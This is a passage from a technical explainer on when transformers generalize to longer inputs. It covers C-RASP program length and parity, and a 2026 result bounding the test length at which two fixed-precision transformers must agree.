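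Zetzsche and colleagues use the result to explain an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. No C-RASP program can decide whether the number of *a*s in a string is even, and transformers fail to length-generalize on this task. If the strings contain at most 50 *a*s, a program can list the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), but transformers still fail. The list makes the program's length proportional to the limit on the number of *a*s, so the bound on the number of training strings is exponential in that limit. A program that checks whether there are more than 50 *a*s only has to store the number 50, so the bound is far lower, and transformers do well on this task. The explanation is plausible, but an upper bound on the examples needed doesn't prove that a learner needs that many.

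A finite-state machine needs only two states for the same evenness task, so a program that is short in one language may have no short equivalent in another. A short program can predict what the network does on long inputs only if the program's language suits the network.

### A test length for fixed-precision transformers

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) has the result for transformers that is closest to the transducer bound. It covers fixed-precision transformers whose only information about position is the order in which they read the symbols. If two such transformers agree on every string up to a length *C*, which one can compute from their sizes, they agree on all strings.

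The proof turns the pair into a finite-state machine that reads a string and indicates whether the two outputs have differed yet. This machine can never return to a state it has left, because a transformer never removes anything from its record of earlier symbols. Each symbol therefore either leaves the state unchanged or moves the machine to a new one. If a long string leads to a disagreement, the string that remains after deleting every symbol that left the state unchanged leads to it too. So *C* only has to be as long as the longest chain of different states.

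For example, suppose one transformer outputs 1 once a string has started with *a* and later contained a *b*, and another outputs 1 only once a further *a* has followed the *b*. They disagree after *abbbbb*, but the last four *b*s change nothing, so the two transformers already disagree after *ab*.

For realistic networks, the guaranteed length can be huge. One of the two formulas for *C* contains the number of values that the number format can represent, raised to a power slightly above the number of dimensions in an attention head. With 16-bit numbers and 64 dimensions, this term is about $10^{313}$. The other formula grows quickly with the number of different symbols. Henry and colleagues also prove that any general limit on the length of the chain must grow at least in proportion to the number of representable values and the number of layers.

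They then consider a learner that sees only a random sample of strings up to length *K*. Their upper bound on the error rate for longer strings is inversely proportional to the product of the number of samples and the probability that a random string makes *C* changes of state. In the worst case they allow, only one symbol in the alphabet changes the machine's state. With two symbols and *C* = 20, a random string of 20 symbols makes all 20 changes about once in a million times, while a string of 40 does so 56% of the time. Doubling the length of the training strings from 20 to 40 therefore lowers the bound as much as collecting more than half a million times as many strings.
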